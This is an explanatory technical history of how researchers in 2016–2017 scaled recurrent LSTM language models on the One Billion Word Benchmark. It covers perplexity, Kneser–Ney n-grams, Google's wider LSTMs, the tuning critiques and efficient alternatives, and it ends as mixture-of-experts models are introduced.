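# Early Evidence That Larger Recurrent Language Models Keep Improving, 2016–2017

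## What a recurrent language model is and how its progress was measured

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or character, given the text so far. Speech recognisers, machine translators and phone keyboards used such models well before chatbots existed, and today's large language models learn most of their language ability from the same prediction task. In the mid-2010s the most promising language models were recurrent networks, neural networks that process text one step at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier text, called the state.

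Between February 2016 and December 2017, researchers at Google and at Baidu, the Chinese search company, made recurrent language models far larger, trained them on more text and found that their predictions kept improving. Google's *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) lowered the best single-model score on a public test from 51.3 to 30.0, where lower is better. How much we can conclude from such results depends on what the score measures and which parts of the networks grew.

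### Predicting the next word

"I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish" sound nearly alike. A speech recogniser can pick the right one if it has a language model that gives the first string a higher probability, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, point out. The probability of a whole sentence comes from next-word probabilities by the chain rule:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

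Their textbook illustrates this with a small model built from questions about restaurants in Berkeley, which predicts each word from only the one before it. For "i want english food", the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to "i" as the first word, 0.33 to "want" after "i", 0.0011 to "english" after "want", 0.5 to "food" after "english", and 0.68 to the sentence ending after "food". The probability of the whole sentence is the product of these, about 0.000031. The chain rule is exact, so a model that gives the correct probabilities for the next word in every context also gives the correct probability for every sentence.

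### Loss and perplexity

Multiplying thousands of small probabilities gives unusably tiny numbers, so researchers take logarithms and average them. The result is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

The loss is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss per word in nats.

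If a model gives each of 30 words a probability of 1/30 at every step, its loss is ln 30, or about 3.40 nats (4.91 bits), and its perplexity is 30. Real models assign unequal probabilities, so perplexity is better read as a weighted number of options. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a language with three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on this text, while one that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89, although the language still has three words.

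Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a one-point drop in perplexity lowers the loss more when perplexity is already low. Going from 60 to 50 lowers the loss by ln(60/50), or 0.18 nats, while going from 30 to 20 lowers it by 0.41. For small changes, the drop in loss is roughly the drop in perplexity divided by the perplexity, so one point at 30 lowers the loss about as much as two points at 60. Percentage drops in perplexity can also be misleading. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, noted that a fall from 100 to 90 sounds like a 10% improvement but cuts the loss by 2%, from 6.64 bits to 6.49. Goodman suspected that researchers preferred to report perplexity because the numbers sounded better.

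Perplexities are also comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, because prediction is easier when all rare words are replaced with a single "unknown" word.

### N-gram models and Kneser–Ney smoothing

For decades, the standard way to estimate next-word probabilities was to count word sequences in a training text. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model assumes that the next word depends only on the previous n − 1 words. A trigram model estimates the probability of "Tuesday" after "party on" by dividing the number of times "party on Tuesday" occurs in the training text by the number of times "party on" occurs.

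In Goodman's example, a training text might contain "party on" twenty times but never "party on Tuesday", so the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of zero after "party on". A single such zero in the test text makes the perplexity infinite. Smoothing methods prevent this by moving a little probability from word sequences that appear in the training text to sequences that don't.

Kneser–Ney smoothing is the method that Goodman found best in every setting he tried. Its main idea concerns how to share out the probability it has taken away. "Francisco" is a fairly common word, so a naive method would consider it a decent guess after "on". But it almost always follows "San". Kneser–Ney smoothing looks at how many different words a word has followed, and on that measure "Francisco" scores low and "Tuesday" scores high. For a model that looks back one word, the interpolated version gives a word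 $b$ this probability of following a word $a$:

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{\max(C(ab)-D,\,0)}{C(a)}+\lambda(a)\,\frac{M(b)}{M_{\text{total}}}$$

C is a count in the training text, D is a fixed discount, and λ is chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. M(b) is the number of different words that come directly before b in the training text, and the total is the sum of M over the vocabulary. Longer n-grams use the same method repeatedly, mixing each length with the next shorter one.

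N-gram models are quick to build, but longer n-grams improve them little because most long word sequences occur too rarely to give useful counts. Goodman tested up to 20-grams on as many as 284 million words and found that the benefit leveled off between 5-grams and 7-grams. It also leveled off on the larger benchmark that the 2016 work used. In *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014), the perplexity of Kneser–Ney models on that benchmark fell from 67.6 with 5-grams to 64.3 with 6-grams, 63.2 with 7-grams and 62.9 with 8-grams. With Katz smoothing, an older method, longer n-grams made the results worse.

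### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network has no fixed window. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, describe the simple version in three steps. The network looks up a vector for the current word, its embedding $e_t$. It combines this vector with the previous state to get a new state, and it turns the new state into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

$$h_t=g(Uh_{t-1}+We_t),\qquad \hat y_t=\mathrm{softmax}(Vh_t)$$

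U, W and V are tables of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The state $h_t$ is a list of numbers whose length is the state size. A network with a state size of 1,024 must store all it retains about the preceding text in 1,024 numbers.

In principle the state can hold information from the first word, but simple recurrent networks are poor at this. For example, to predict "were" in "The flights the airline was canceling were full", the network has to retain the plural "flights" past the singular "airline". This is hard to learn because training passes an error signal backwards through the steps, and repeated multiplication tends to shrink that signal to almost nothing before it reaches the relevant word.

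Long short-term memory, or LSTM, is a recurrent network from 1997 that addresses this with a separate memory vector, $c_t$, and three gates. Each gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input $x_t$ and the previous state. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old memory, the input gate $i_t$ scales the new candidate content $g_t$, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory shows in the state:

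$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. When a forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, a number in the memory stays almost unchanged over many steps, so the network can retain information about "flights" until it reaches the verb.

An LSTM has four sets of weights where a simple recurrent network has one, and the number of recurrent weights grows with the square of the state size. Sak, Senior and Beaufays, working on speech recognition at Google, reduced this number by adding a projection layer (*Long Short-Term Memory Based Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*, 2014). The layer compresses the LSTM's output into a shorter vector, and only that vector goes to the next step and to the output layer. With $n_c$ memory cells and a projection to $n_r$ numbers, the recurrent connections need $4n_cn_r$ weights,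 plus $n_cn_r$ for the projection, instead of $4n_c^2$. For 8,192 cells and a projection to 1,024, sizes that Google used in 2016, that is 42 million weights instead of 268 million. In their speech experiments, LSTMs with projections were also more accurate than standard LSTMs with the same number of parameters.

### Where the parameters are

These models had far more parameters in their two tables of word vectors than in the rest of the network, including the recurrent part, because the vocabulary had nearly 800,000 words. Each word needs one vector at the input, called its embedding, and another at the output, where the softmax scores it.

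One of the smaller models in Jozefowicz and colleagues' paper has 2,048 memory cells, whose output is projected down to 512 numbers. It also uses 512 numbers per word, so the input and output tables have about 406 million parameters each. The LSTM between them has about 9.4 million by Sak and colleagues' formula, or a little over 1% of the total. A version with only 512 cells has 0.82 billion parameters, compared with 0.83 billion for the version with 2,048, so the total barely reflects a fourfold difference in memory cells.

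The different kinds of parameters also require very different amounts of computation. Each step looks up only one row of the embedding table but uses all the recurrent weights. The softmax would require by far the most computation if training computed it in full, since every step would need a score for every word in the vocabulary. Researchers avoided this by training the network to tell the true next word from a random sample of others, and computed the full softmax only when they measured perplexity. So a model's parameter count is a bad guide both to its compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run it) and to how much it can retain about a sentence.

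### The One Billion Word Benchmark

In December 2013, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues at Google, the University of Edinburgh and Cantab Research, a speech technology company in Cambridge, released the benchmark described in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*. They wanted a dataset large enough to matter in practice and free for anyone to use. They started with about 2.9 billion words of English, mostly news, from a 2011 machine translation workshop. Removing duplicate sentences left 829,250,940 words. They dropped every word that occurred fewer than three times, which left a vocabulary of 793,471 entries, and replaced the dropped words with an "unknown" marker, which makes up 0.28% of the test text. They then shuffled the sentences, held out 1% of them and used one fiftieth of that, 159,658 words, as the test set.

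Removing duplicates prevents a model from scoring well by memorising test sentences that also appear in the training text. Because the sentences are in random order, the one before the current sentence comes from an unrelated article, so a model cannot use the names, topics or quotations that run through a news story to predict what follows. The 6,075 test sentences average about 26 words, and most predictions have less useful context than that. Chelba and colleagues warned that the benchmark is no use for studying dependencies across sentences. The missing context probably makes n-gram models look better by comparison, since they would not have used it anyway. It also complicates later comparisons between recurrent networks and Transformers, the attention-based architecture that replaced them.

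Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, also criticized the benchmark's text. They trained identical models on web pages collected in 2013, 2016 and 2020, and the models trained on later pages did worse on the benchmark. More recent knowledge of the world therefore lowered a model's score. The paper concluded that the benchmark shows how well a model can learn one fixed distribution of text and should not count as a measure of general language ability. This is a serious objection to using the benchmark to rank language models. It is a much weaker objection to experiments on size, in which every model trains and tests on the same 2011 news and only the network changes.

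### Recurrent networks at this scale before 2016

A Kneser–Ney 5-gram model scored 67.6 on the benchmark and took three hours to build on 100 processors. Chelba and colleagues got much better results from recurrent networks, but they ran each one alongside a maximum-entropy model, a simpler model that uses sequences of up to nine words. With state sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024, the combined models scored 58.3, 54.5 and 51.3. Each increase in state size improved the score, while the total stayed at roughly 20 billion parameters. Averaging all their models, with weights tuned on held-out text, gave 43.8.

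In early 2016, Jozefowicz and colleagues reported that recurrent networks in the existing literature did very well when combined with n-grams but worse on their own. A purely count-based method could still come close to the best hybrid. The sparse non-negative matrix model, which counts word patterns with gaps as well as unbroken ones, had reached a perplexity of 52.9.

The most direct earlier test of size came from Cantab Research. In *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2015), Williams, Prasad and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, not LSTMs, on graphics processors and doubled the state size five times, from 128 to 4,096. To reduce computation in the output layer, they limited the networks to the 64,000 most frequent words and blended their predictions with those of a full 5-gram model, which supplied the probabilities of rare words. In *BlackOut* (2015), Ji, Vishwanathan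 and colleagues, mostly at Intel, repeated the series on ordinary processors with a different sampling method, which gave the paper its name. All the perplexities in the table are for a network combined with a 5-gram model.

| State size | Parameters of the network (millions) | Of these, recurrent (millions) | Perplexity, Cantab series | Perplexity, BlackOut series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16.4 | 0.02 | 60.8 | 59.0 |
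| 256 | 32.8 | 0.07 | 57.3 | 55.1 |
| 512 | 65.8 | 0.26 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| 1,024 | 132 | 1.0 | 48.9 | 47.6 |
| 2,048 | 266 | 4.2 | 45.2 | 43.9 |
| 4,096 | 541 | 16.8 | 42.4 | 42.0 |

The recurrent parameters column gives the square of the state size; nearly all the other parameters are in the embedding and softmax. In the Cantab series, each doubling of the state size lowered the loss by between 0.06 and 0.08 nats. Two teams with different hardware and training methods got nearly the same curve, so the steady improvement is unlikely to be an accident of one setup. In both series the final doubling lowered the loss by less than the one before it (0.06 nats after 0.08 for Cantab, and 0.04 after 0.08 for BlackOut). With one run per size, it is hard to know whether the curve was flattening or the largest networks needed more training. As the networks grew, training time at Cantab rose from 6 hours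 to more than 14 days.

The network's own parameters grew 33-fold, but the whole system grew by only 30% by Ji and colleagues' count, which included the 1.7 billion parameters of the 5-gram model.

Williams and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, drawing on their own collection of about 8 billion words, mostly news and Wikipedia, and testing on transcripts of TED talks. They fitted a curve to their 5-gram results and estimated that no amount of text would get a 5-gram model below a perplexity of about 73. A recurrent network with a state size of 8,192 reached 57.5 after training on 1 billion words. A network with a state size of 2,048 stopped benefiting from additional randomly chosen text at about 4 billion words, which they addressed by enlarging the state along with the data. The gains carried over to speech recognition, where rescoring candidate transcripts with the largest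 networks cut word errors by 18% on average, compared with using the n-gram model alone.

They concluded that recurrent networks now beat 5-grams at any amount of training data. Nobody had yet shown this for a recurrent network used alone on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which has an enormous vocabulary. Ji and colleagues trained one with a vocabulary of one million words and a state size of 2,048. It had 4.1 billion parameters, trained for 175 hours on one machine, and scored 68.3. An LSTM with 512 units, which Le and colleagues had trained on 32 machines, scored 68.8. The 5-gram model was still a little better than either at 67.6, though the comparison is rough because the vocabularies differ slightly.

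## Larger recurrent states: Google's 2016 experiments on one billion words

Jozefowicz and four colleagues at Google Brain wanted to show how well large recurrent networks could do on the One Billion Word Benchmark. They thought researchers relied too much on the Penn Treebank, a news dataset about a thousand times smaller. With so little text, the main problem is overfitting, where a network memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. On a billion words, they argued, the harder problem is fitting the training text, so a larger network should help.

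Even one of Google's smaller LSTMs beat the old record perplexity of 51.3 after two hours of training. But Google's networks differed from earlier ones in much more than size.

### Importance sampling

In the team's largest two-layer network, the LSTM passes 1,024 numbers to the softmax. For each word of text, the softmax takes 812 million multiplications to score all 793,471 words in the vocabulary, while the LSTM takes about 151 million.

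To avoid most of this cost during training, the team used importance sampling, in which the network only has to pick out the real next word from a set that also contains k random "noise" words. Let $p_d(w)$ be the true probability of word w given the preceding text, and $p_n(w)$ the probability of drawing w as noise. If the i-th word in the set is the real one, the probability of getting this set is $p_d(w_i)$ times the noise probabilities of all the other words. That equals $p_d(w_i)/p_n(w_i)$ times the noise probabilities of all the words including the i-th, and this last product is the same whichever word is real. So only the ratio matters:

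$$P(w_i\text{ is the real word}\mid\text{the set})\;\propto\;\frac{p_d(w_i)}{p_n(w_i)}$$

The network computes a score $s(w)$ for each word in the set, and training applies a small softmax to $s(w)-\ln p_n(w)$. Subtracting $\ln p_n(w)$ corrects for how often common words appear as noise. The fit is best when $s(w)$ equals $\ln p_d(w)$ plus a constant, so at test time an ordinary softmax over the scores of the whole vocabulary gives the next-word probabilities.

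At each training step the network read 128 streams of text, 20 words at a time, which gave it 2,560 words to predict. The team drew 8,192 noise words per step and used the same ones for all 2,560 predictions, so a graphics processor (GPU) could do the work as one large matrix multiplication. This took about 100 times less computation than the full softmax. For the largest network, it took 8.4 million multiplications per word instead of 812 million. The LSTM now took the largest share of the computation, and enlarging its state became worthwhile.

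Jozefowicz and colleagues compared importance sampling with noise contrastive estimation, a similar method that makes a separate yes-or-no classification for each word. They suspected that importance sampling would work better because raising one word's score in its softmax lowers the others. With an LSTM of 2,048 memory cells, importance sampling reached a perplexity of 60 after one pass through the training text, compared with 97 for noise contrastive estimation. The perplexities were 47.5 and 58 after five passes, and 43.7 and 46.1 after fifty. The final difference is only 0.05 nats, so the main benefit of importance sampling was faster training.

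### Projections and spelling

The projection layer, which shortens the LSTM's output, mattered as much for the size of the word tables as for the recurrent weights. With 8,192 memory cells and no projection, the output table alone would need 8,192 numbers per word, or 6.5 billion parameters in total. Projecting down to 1,024 numbers per word reduces that to 0.81 billion.

For their best model, the team also replaced the input table with a small convolutional network that builds each word's vector from its spelling. Filters slide along the letters, and each responds to a short pattern, such as a particular ending. The network keeps the strongest response of each filter, and further layers turn these responses into a vector. Because every word uses the same filters, the network needed only 72 million parameters, compared with about 820 million for the table. It can also produce vectors for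 words that weren't in the training data. The nearest neighbour of the misspelling "incerdible", for example, was "incredible". Perplexity fell from 30.6 to 30.0, even though the model had over 40% fewer parameters.

Doing the same at the output worked much less well. Jozefowicz and colleagues froze the trained LSTM and replaced the output table with a second spelling network, which they called a CNN softmax. This cut the whole model to 0.29 billion parameters but raised perplexity to 39.8. They found that the network had trouble separating words with similar spellings and very different meanings, so they gave each word a small correction vector of its own:

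$$z_w=h^{\top}\,\mathrm{CNN}(\text{letters of }w)+h^{\top}M\,\mathrm{corr}_w$$

Here $z_w$ is the word's score, h is the LSTM's output, $\mathrm{corr}_w$ is a vector of 128 numbers, and M is a matrix that expands that vector to the length of h. The correction added about 100 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 35.8. In a third version, a small LSTM predicted the next word one letter at a time and reached a perplexity of 47.9.

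The model therefore depended on its output table, but its input table was mostly replaceable. The experiments probably exaggerate the damage, since the LSTM could not adapt to its new output layer. Still, they are evidence against dismissing all embedding and softmax parameters as unimportant.

Training ran on 32 Tesla K40 GPUs, each sending its updates without waiting for the others. The team found large LSTMs fairly easy to train and used the same learning rate for almost all of them. The best model took about 5 days to reach a perplexity of 35, 10 days to reach 32.5 and 3 weeks to reach its final score.

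### Widening the state

The table lists the main single models. The LSTM column counts the parameters outside the embedding and softmax. Most of these counts come from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), a Google paper that used the 2016 networks for comparison. The counts for the single-layer networks with 8,192 cells follow from Sak and colleagues' formula, assuming the word vectors are as long as the projection.

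| Memory cells | Projection | LSTM parameters (millions) | All parameters (billions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 2.4 | 0.82 | 54.1 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 4.7 | 0.82 | 48.2 |
| 2,048 | 512 | 9.4 | 0.83 | 43.7 |
| 8,192, no dropout | 2,048 | 151 | 3.3 | 37.9 |
| 8,192, with dropout | 2,048 | 151 | 3.3 | 32.2 |
| 8,192 in each of two layers | 1,024 | 151 | 1.8 | 30.6 |
| The same, with spelling-based inputs | 1,024 | 151 | 1.04 | 30.0 |

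The first three rows are the paper's cleanest test of size because only the number of memory cells changes, while the word tables, projection and sampling method stay the same. Going from 512 to 1,024 cells lowered the loss by 0.12 nats, and going from 1,024 to 2,048 lowered it by another 0.10. Over both steps, perplexity fell by a fifth, though the network gained only about 7 million parameters, less than 1% of the total.

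Each doubling lowered the loss somewhat more than in the Cantab Research series, where the reduction was 0.06 to 0.08 nats. This difference is to be expected because Cantab blended its networks with a 5-gram model that already made some of the same predictions.

Google's best model had a twentieth as many parameters as the previous record holder, a 20-billion-parameter hybrid. But almost all of the hybrid's parameters were in its word vectors and its table of word sequences. Its recurrent network, with a state size of 1,024, had only about a million recurrent weights, while the LSTM layers in Google's model had 151 million parameters, more than a hundred times as many. When Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote that "size matters", they meant the size of the LSTM layer.

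It's less clear that the larger state itself caused the improvement. A wider LSTM also has more weights and does more arithmetic per word, and in the first three rows both grew fourfold along with the state. Shazeer and colleagues trained several networks that help separate these effects, all for ten passes under the same training regime. Each had between 8.4 and 9.4 million parameters outside its word tables.

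The LSTM with 2,048 cells reached 44.7. Two other networks each had two 512-cell LSTM layers separated by ordinary feed-forward layers, which carry no memory from one word to the next. These networks had half as many memory cells but used nearly as much computation, and they scored 46.1 and 45.7. Their loss was only 0.02 to 0.03 nats higher, whereas halving both the cells and the computation in Google's 2016 series raised it by 0.10. Much of the benefit of a wider LSTM seems to come from the extra computation on each word, wherever in the network it happens.

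Jozefowicz and colleagues also noted that longer word vectors and projections improved the results but added many parameters. The projection grew fourfold between the table's 2,048-cell and 8,192-cell models, so the difference in their results may not be due to the number of cells alone.

### Dropout, depth, training time and ensembles

From the smallest network to the best one, the loss fell by 0.59 nats. It can be split into the steps between successive rows of the results:

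| Change | Perplexity | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| From 512 to 2,048 memory cells | 54.1 to 43.7 | 0.21 |
| From 2,048 to 8,192 cells, with a longer projection and no dropout | 43.7 to 37.9 | 0.14 |
| Dropout | 37.9 to 32.2 | 0.16 |
| Two layers with a shorter projection | 32.2 to 30.6 | 0.05 |
| Spelling-based inputs | 30.6 to 30.0 | 0.02 |

By this calculation, widening the network accounted for about three-fifths of the improvement. That share depends on the order of the steps, though, and the effect of dropout is especially hard to separate from that of size.

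Dropout reduces overfitting by setting a random fraction of the numbers passing between layers to zero at each training step, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Jozefowicz and colleagues were surprised that, even on this dataset, an LSTM with 2,048 cells began to do worse on new text if they trained it long enough. They used 10% dropout for networks with up to 4,096 cells and found 25% significantly better for larger ones, although their results list 50% for the network that scored 32.2.

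Adding dropout to the 8,192-cell network helped more than doubling the state had at smaller sizes. Comparing the 8,192-cell network without dropout to the 2,048-cell network, which had 10% dropout, therefore understates the benefit of size. Comparing the two with dropout gives a fall of 0.31 nats, but part of that must be due to the better dropout setting. A larger network needs more regularization (methods against overfitting) before its size helps, so the gains from size and dropout partly overlap.

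Even with dropout, perplexity could be as much as 6 points lower on the training text than on the test text. The gap shrank when the team limited the vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words. They took this as a sign that the network had too many parameters for rare words. If so, much of the overfitting happened in the word tables, and the recurrent layers could probably have been made larger.

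Adding layers looks like another way to enlarge the network, with little advantage of its own at this scale. The two-layer network did beat the single-layer one with 8,192 cells by 0.05 nats, with as many LSTM parameters and about half as many parameters overall. But it also had twice as many memory cells, and the dropout rates may have differed. Other teams found larger gains from a second layer. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017), which used code that Jozefowicz had released, reported that a second layer lowered perplexity from 48 to 43. But adding a layer also adds parameters and computation. When Shazeer and colleagues compared networks that needed similar amounts of computation, four layers of 512 cells did slightly worse than one layer of 2,048, with a perplexity of 46.0 against 44.7.

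The best networks also trained for much longer. Shazeer and colleagues list scores after ten passes alongside the final ones. After the tenth pass, the 2,048-cell LSTM improved from 45.0 to 43.7, or 0.03 nats, while the large two-layer network improved from 34.7 to 30.6, or 0.13 nats. The large network already led by 0.26 nats after ten passes, and longer training widened its lead to 0.36. Size and training time reinforced each other, much as size and dropout did. However, each pass took far more computation for the larger network, so equal numbers of passes did not mean equal computation.

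Averaging the predictions of ten LSTMs with tuned weights lowered perplexity to 26.1. Adding the count-based sparse non-negative matrix model gave the paper's best result, 23.7, compared with 41.0 for the best earlier ensemble. An ensemble of ten multiplies the computation by ten without enlarging any network, so its score should not count as evidence for larger states.

Jozefowicz and colleagues concluded that n-grams now added little, and a 5-gram model did improve the ten LSTMs by only 0.04 nats. But the more elaborate count-based model improved them by 0.10 nats, about as much as the doubling from 1,024 to 2,048 cells, so the LSTMs had evidently not learned everything that counts could provide. This was not simply a weakness on rare words. When the team sorted the test words into 25 groups by frequency, their best single LSTM beat the 5-gram model in every group, by the largest margin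 on the rare words.

Google's LSTMs also did much better than earlier networks of the same width, so size alone doesn't explain their results. The LSTM with 512 units that Le and colleagues trained in 2015 had a perplexity of 68.8, while Google's with 512 cells had 54.1, a difference of 0.24 nats. Ji and colleagues' simple recurrent network with a state size of 2,048 had a perplexity of 68.3 on its own, while Google's LSTM with 2,048 cells had 43.7, a difference of 0.45 nats. The type of network accounts for some of the second difference, since Jozefowicz and colleagues found that replacing the LSTM with a simple recurrent network of comparable size raised perplexity by about 5 points. Most of the rest must come from the training method and the amount of training, although nobody tested these separately.

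### Could better tuning explain the gains?

In the summer of 2017, two papers gave reason to question progress in language modelling generally. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) suspected that newer recurrent networks had beaten LSTMs because the newer networks' inventors had tuned them more carefully. At DeepMind, they used an automatic tuner to choose the learning rate, the dropout rates and a few other settings for LSTMs and two newer designs. These were the recurrent highway network, which updates its state several times per word, and NAS, whose internal structure came from an automated search.

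The published scores on the Penn Treebank were 78.4 for a large LSTM from 2014, 65.4 for the highway network and 62.4 for the largest NAS model. After all three were tuned with 24 million parameters each, the LSTM, the oldest design, scored best at 58.3, followed by NAS at 59.7 and the highway network at 62.2.

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) independently reached a perplexity of 57.3 at Salesforce in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, also with a standard LSTM of 24 million parameters. Their main addition was to set a random half of the recurrent weights to zero during training. Without this, perplexity rose to 68.9. Their optimization method averaged the weights from many late training steps, and replacing it with ordinary gradient descent raised perplexity from 57.3 to 63.7.

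Between the 2014 LSTM and the tuned one of Melis and colleagues, the loss fell by 0.30 nats without any increase in size. Going from 10 to 24 million parameters lowered the loss of their best LSTM by only 0.02. In one experiment by Merity and colleagues, lengthening the word vectors to match the LSTM's state increased the network from 24 to 43 million parameters and worsened perplexity from 57.3 to 65.6. Someone who looked only at the Penn Treebank in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that size hardly mattered compared with tuning.

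In the billion-word experiments, the objection applies to comparisons between Google's networks and earlier ones. Google's networks were 0.24 and 0.45 nats better at equal widths, so the fall in perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0 does not measure the effect of size alone. The objection also applies to the largest networks, which had their own dropout setting and trained for three weeks.

The tuning objection is weaker against the series from 512 to 2,048 cells. For tuning to explain that trend, retuning would have to improve the 512-cell network by 0.21 nats without improving the 2,048-cell one. Nobody has ruled this out, and a single learning rate might well suit one width better than another. But the big gains on the Penn Treebank came largely from controlling overfitting, and the narrowest network should overfit least.

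Networks also had much less training text per parameter on the Penn Treebank than on the billion-word dataset. Merity and colleagues trained 24 million parameters for 750 passes over about a million words. Google trained its 2,048-cell network, which had 9.4 million LSTM parameters, for 50 passes over 829 million words. The word tables added another 0.8 billion parameters, but even with those the network had only about one parameter per word of training text, compared with more than twenty on the Penn Treebank. Melis and colleagues found that the three designs performed most similarly on their largest dataset, 100 million characters of Wikipedia, where they judged that regularization mattered least.

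Random variation is also unlikely to explain the gains. Melis and colleagues retrained their best networks from different starting points and estimated that a perplexity gap of 1.0 is reliable on their small datasets. Google's two doublings of width lowered perplexity by 5.9 and 4.5 points. The paper has one run for each width, but Shazeer and colleagues retrained the 2,048-cell network with a different optimizer and got 44.7 after ten passes, against 45.0 for the original. Melis and colleagues themselves thought that the improvements reported when neural models first overtook older methods were often large enough to hold up despite careless tuning.

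A proper test would have tuned each width separately, which wasn't feasible in 2016. DeepMind's tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one network. Google's 2,048-cell LSTM took 34 hours to train on 32 GPUs, so running 1,500 trials one after another would have taken nearly six years.

### Similar perplexities for less computation

Other teams soon showed that Google's scores could be reached with less hardware. *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs* (Grave, Joulin and colleagues, 2016) reduced the computation in the output layer by exploiting the uneven frequency of words. In the Penn Treebank, a fifth of the vocabulary makes up 87% of the text. The paper's adaptive softmax first chooses among the most frequent words and a few clusters of rarer ones. It scores the words inside a cluster only if it chooses that cluster, and it uses shorter vectors for them because there is too little data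 to learn long ones well. Unlike importance sampling, this also saves computation at test time.

With the adaptive softmax, an LSTM with 2,048 units reached a perplexity of 43.9 on the billion-word benchmark in less than three days on one GPU. Google's 2,048-cell LSTM had taken 34 hours on 32 GPUs to reach 43.7. That is about fifteen times as many GPU-hours, though on slower chips. Grave and colleagues used shorter word vectors than Google and no projection. They also used no dropout, which supports the view that regularization was not decisive at this width. Adding a second layer lowered their perplexity to 39.8.

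The strongest challenge to recurrent networks came from the same laboratory, Facebook AI Research. Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, dropped the state altogether. Each layer of their network combines a few neighbouring positions in the text, and stacking layers extends its view to more of the preceding words. The output of a layer is

$$h(X)=(X*W+b)\odot\sigma(X*V+c)$$

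where X is the layer's input, ∗ is a convolution over the text and σ squeezes its argument to between 0 and 1. The second factor is a gate, like those in an LSTM, that controls how much of the first gets through. Since no position has to wait for the state from the one before, the network can process all the words of a sentence at once.

On one GPU, such a network reached a perplexity of 38.1, slightly better than the two-layer LSTM of Grave and colleagues. A larger one reached 31.9 after two weeks on 8 GPUs, whereas Google's comparable LSTM had reached 30.6 after three weeks on 32. The larger network therefore used a sixth of the GPU time, and its loss was 0.04 nats higher. The chips also differed here. In timings by Grave and colleagues, Facebook's ran small matrix multiplications nearly twice as fast as the K40s that Google used, so the reduction after adjusting for chip speed was probably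 closer to threefold.

Dauphin and colleagues also reported that finding a good design was simple because larger models generally did better, so size helped even in a network with no recurrent state. On the small Penn Treebank dataset, their network overfitted and had no clear advantage over an LSTM, which is another reason not to rank designs by their results on small datasets.

In *Factorization tricks for LSTM networks*, Kuchaiev and Ginsburg (2017) of NVIDIA kept Google's two layers of 8,192 cells but removed most of the weights that connect them. The main weight matrix in each layer has 67 million entries. One method replaces it with the product of two thinner matrices, which together have 18 million entries and pass everything through a bottleneck of 512 numbers. The other divides the cells and their inputs into groups with no connections between them, so using two groups halves the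 number of weights in the main matrix.

They first reported a perplexity of 23.36 after three weeks on one machine with 8 GPUs, which would have been far better than any other single model. In February 2018 they published a corrected version, acknowledging errors in earlier ones. After a week on 4 GPUs, the reduced networks reached perplexities of 36.0 and 36.3, compared with 35.1 for Google's original design. By then, Dauphin and colleagues had already included the incorrect figure in their table of results.

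The corrected result is more modest. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg kept the number of memory cells unchanged and removed about 44% of the LSTM's parameters by splitting it into two groups, or about 65% by using the thinner matrices. Either change raised the loss by only about 0.03 nats. Shazeer and colleagues had seen a similarly small increase when they halved the number of memory cells and kept the computation nearly the same. Neither the state nor the recurrent weights can therefore explain all of the improvement in Google's series, where the two always grew together.

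## More parameters at the same computing cost: mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary neural network is dense, meaning it uses every parameter outside its word tables on every word. Google's 2016 experiments therefore could not separate the effect of extra parameters from the effect of extra arithmetic.

Dense networks also need much more computation as they grow. The arithmetic needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of words, so a network with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, needs about a hundred times as much arithmetic. Shazeer and colleagues thought that computers were not improving fast enough to meet this demand. In January 2017 they described recurrent language models with up to 137 billion parameters that performed fewer than 10 million multiplications per word outside the softmax, about as many as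 Google's 2,048-cell LSTM.

"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" (2017) measured a model's capacity, or how much it can absorb from its training data, by its number of parameters, and its computing cost by the number of multiplications per word. The main experiments increased the number of parameters while keeping the multiplications per word nearly constant.

### Running only part of a network

An embedding table has many parameters but requires little computation. Yoshua Bengio pointed this out in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) and asked how to get the same effect in the rest of a network. He called the idea conditional computation, meaning that the input determines which parts of the network run.

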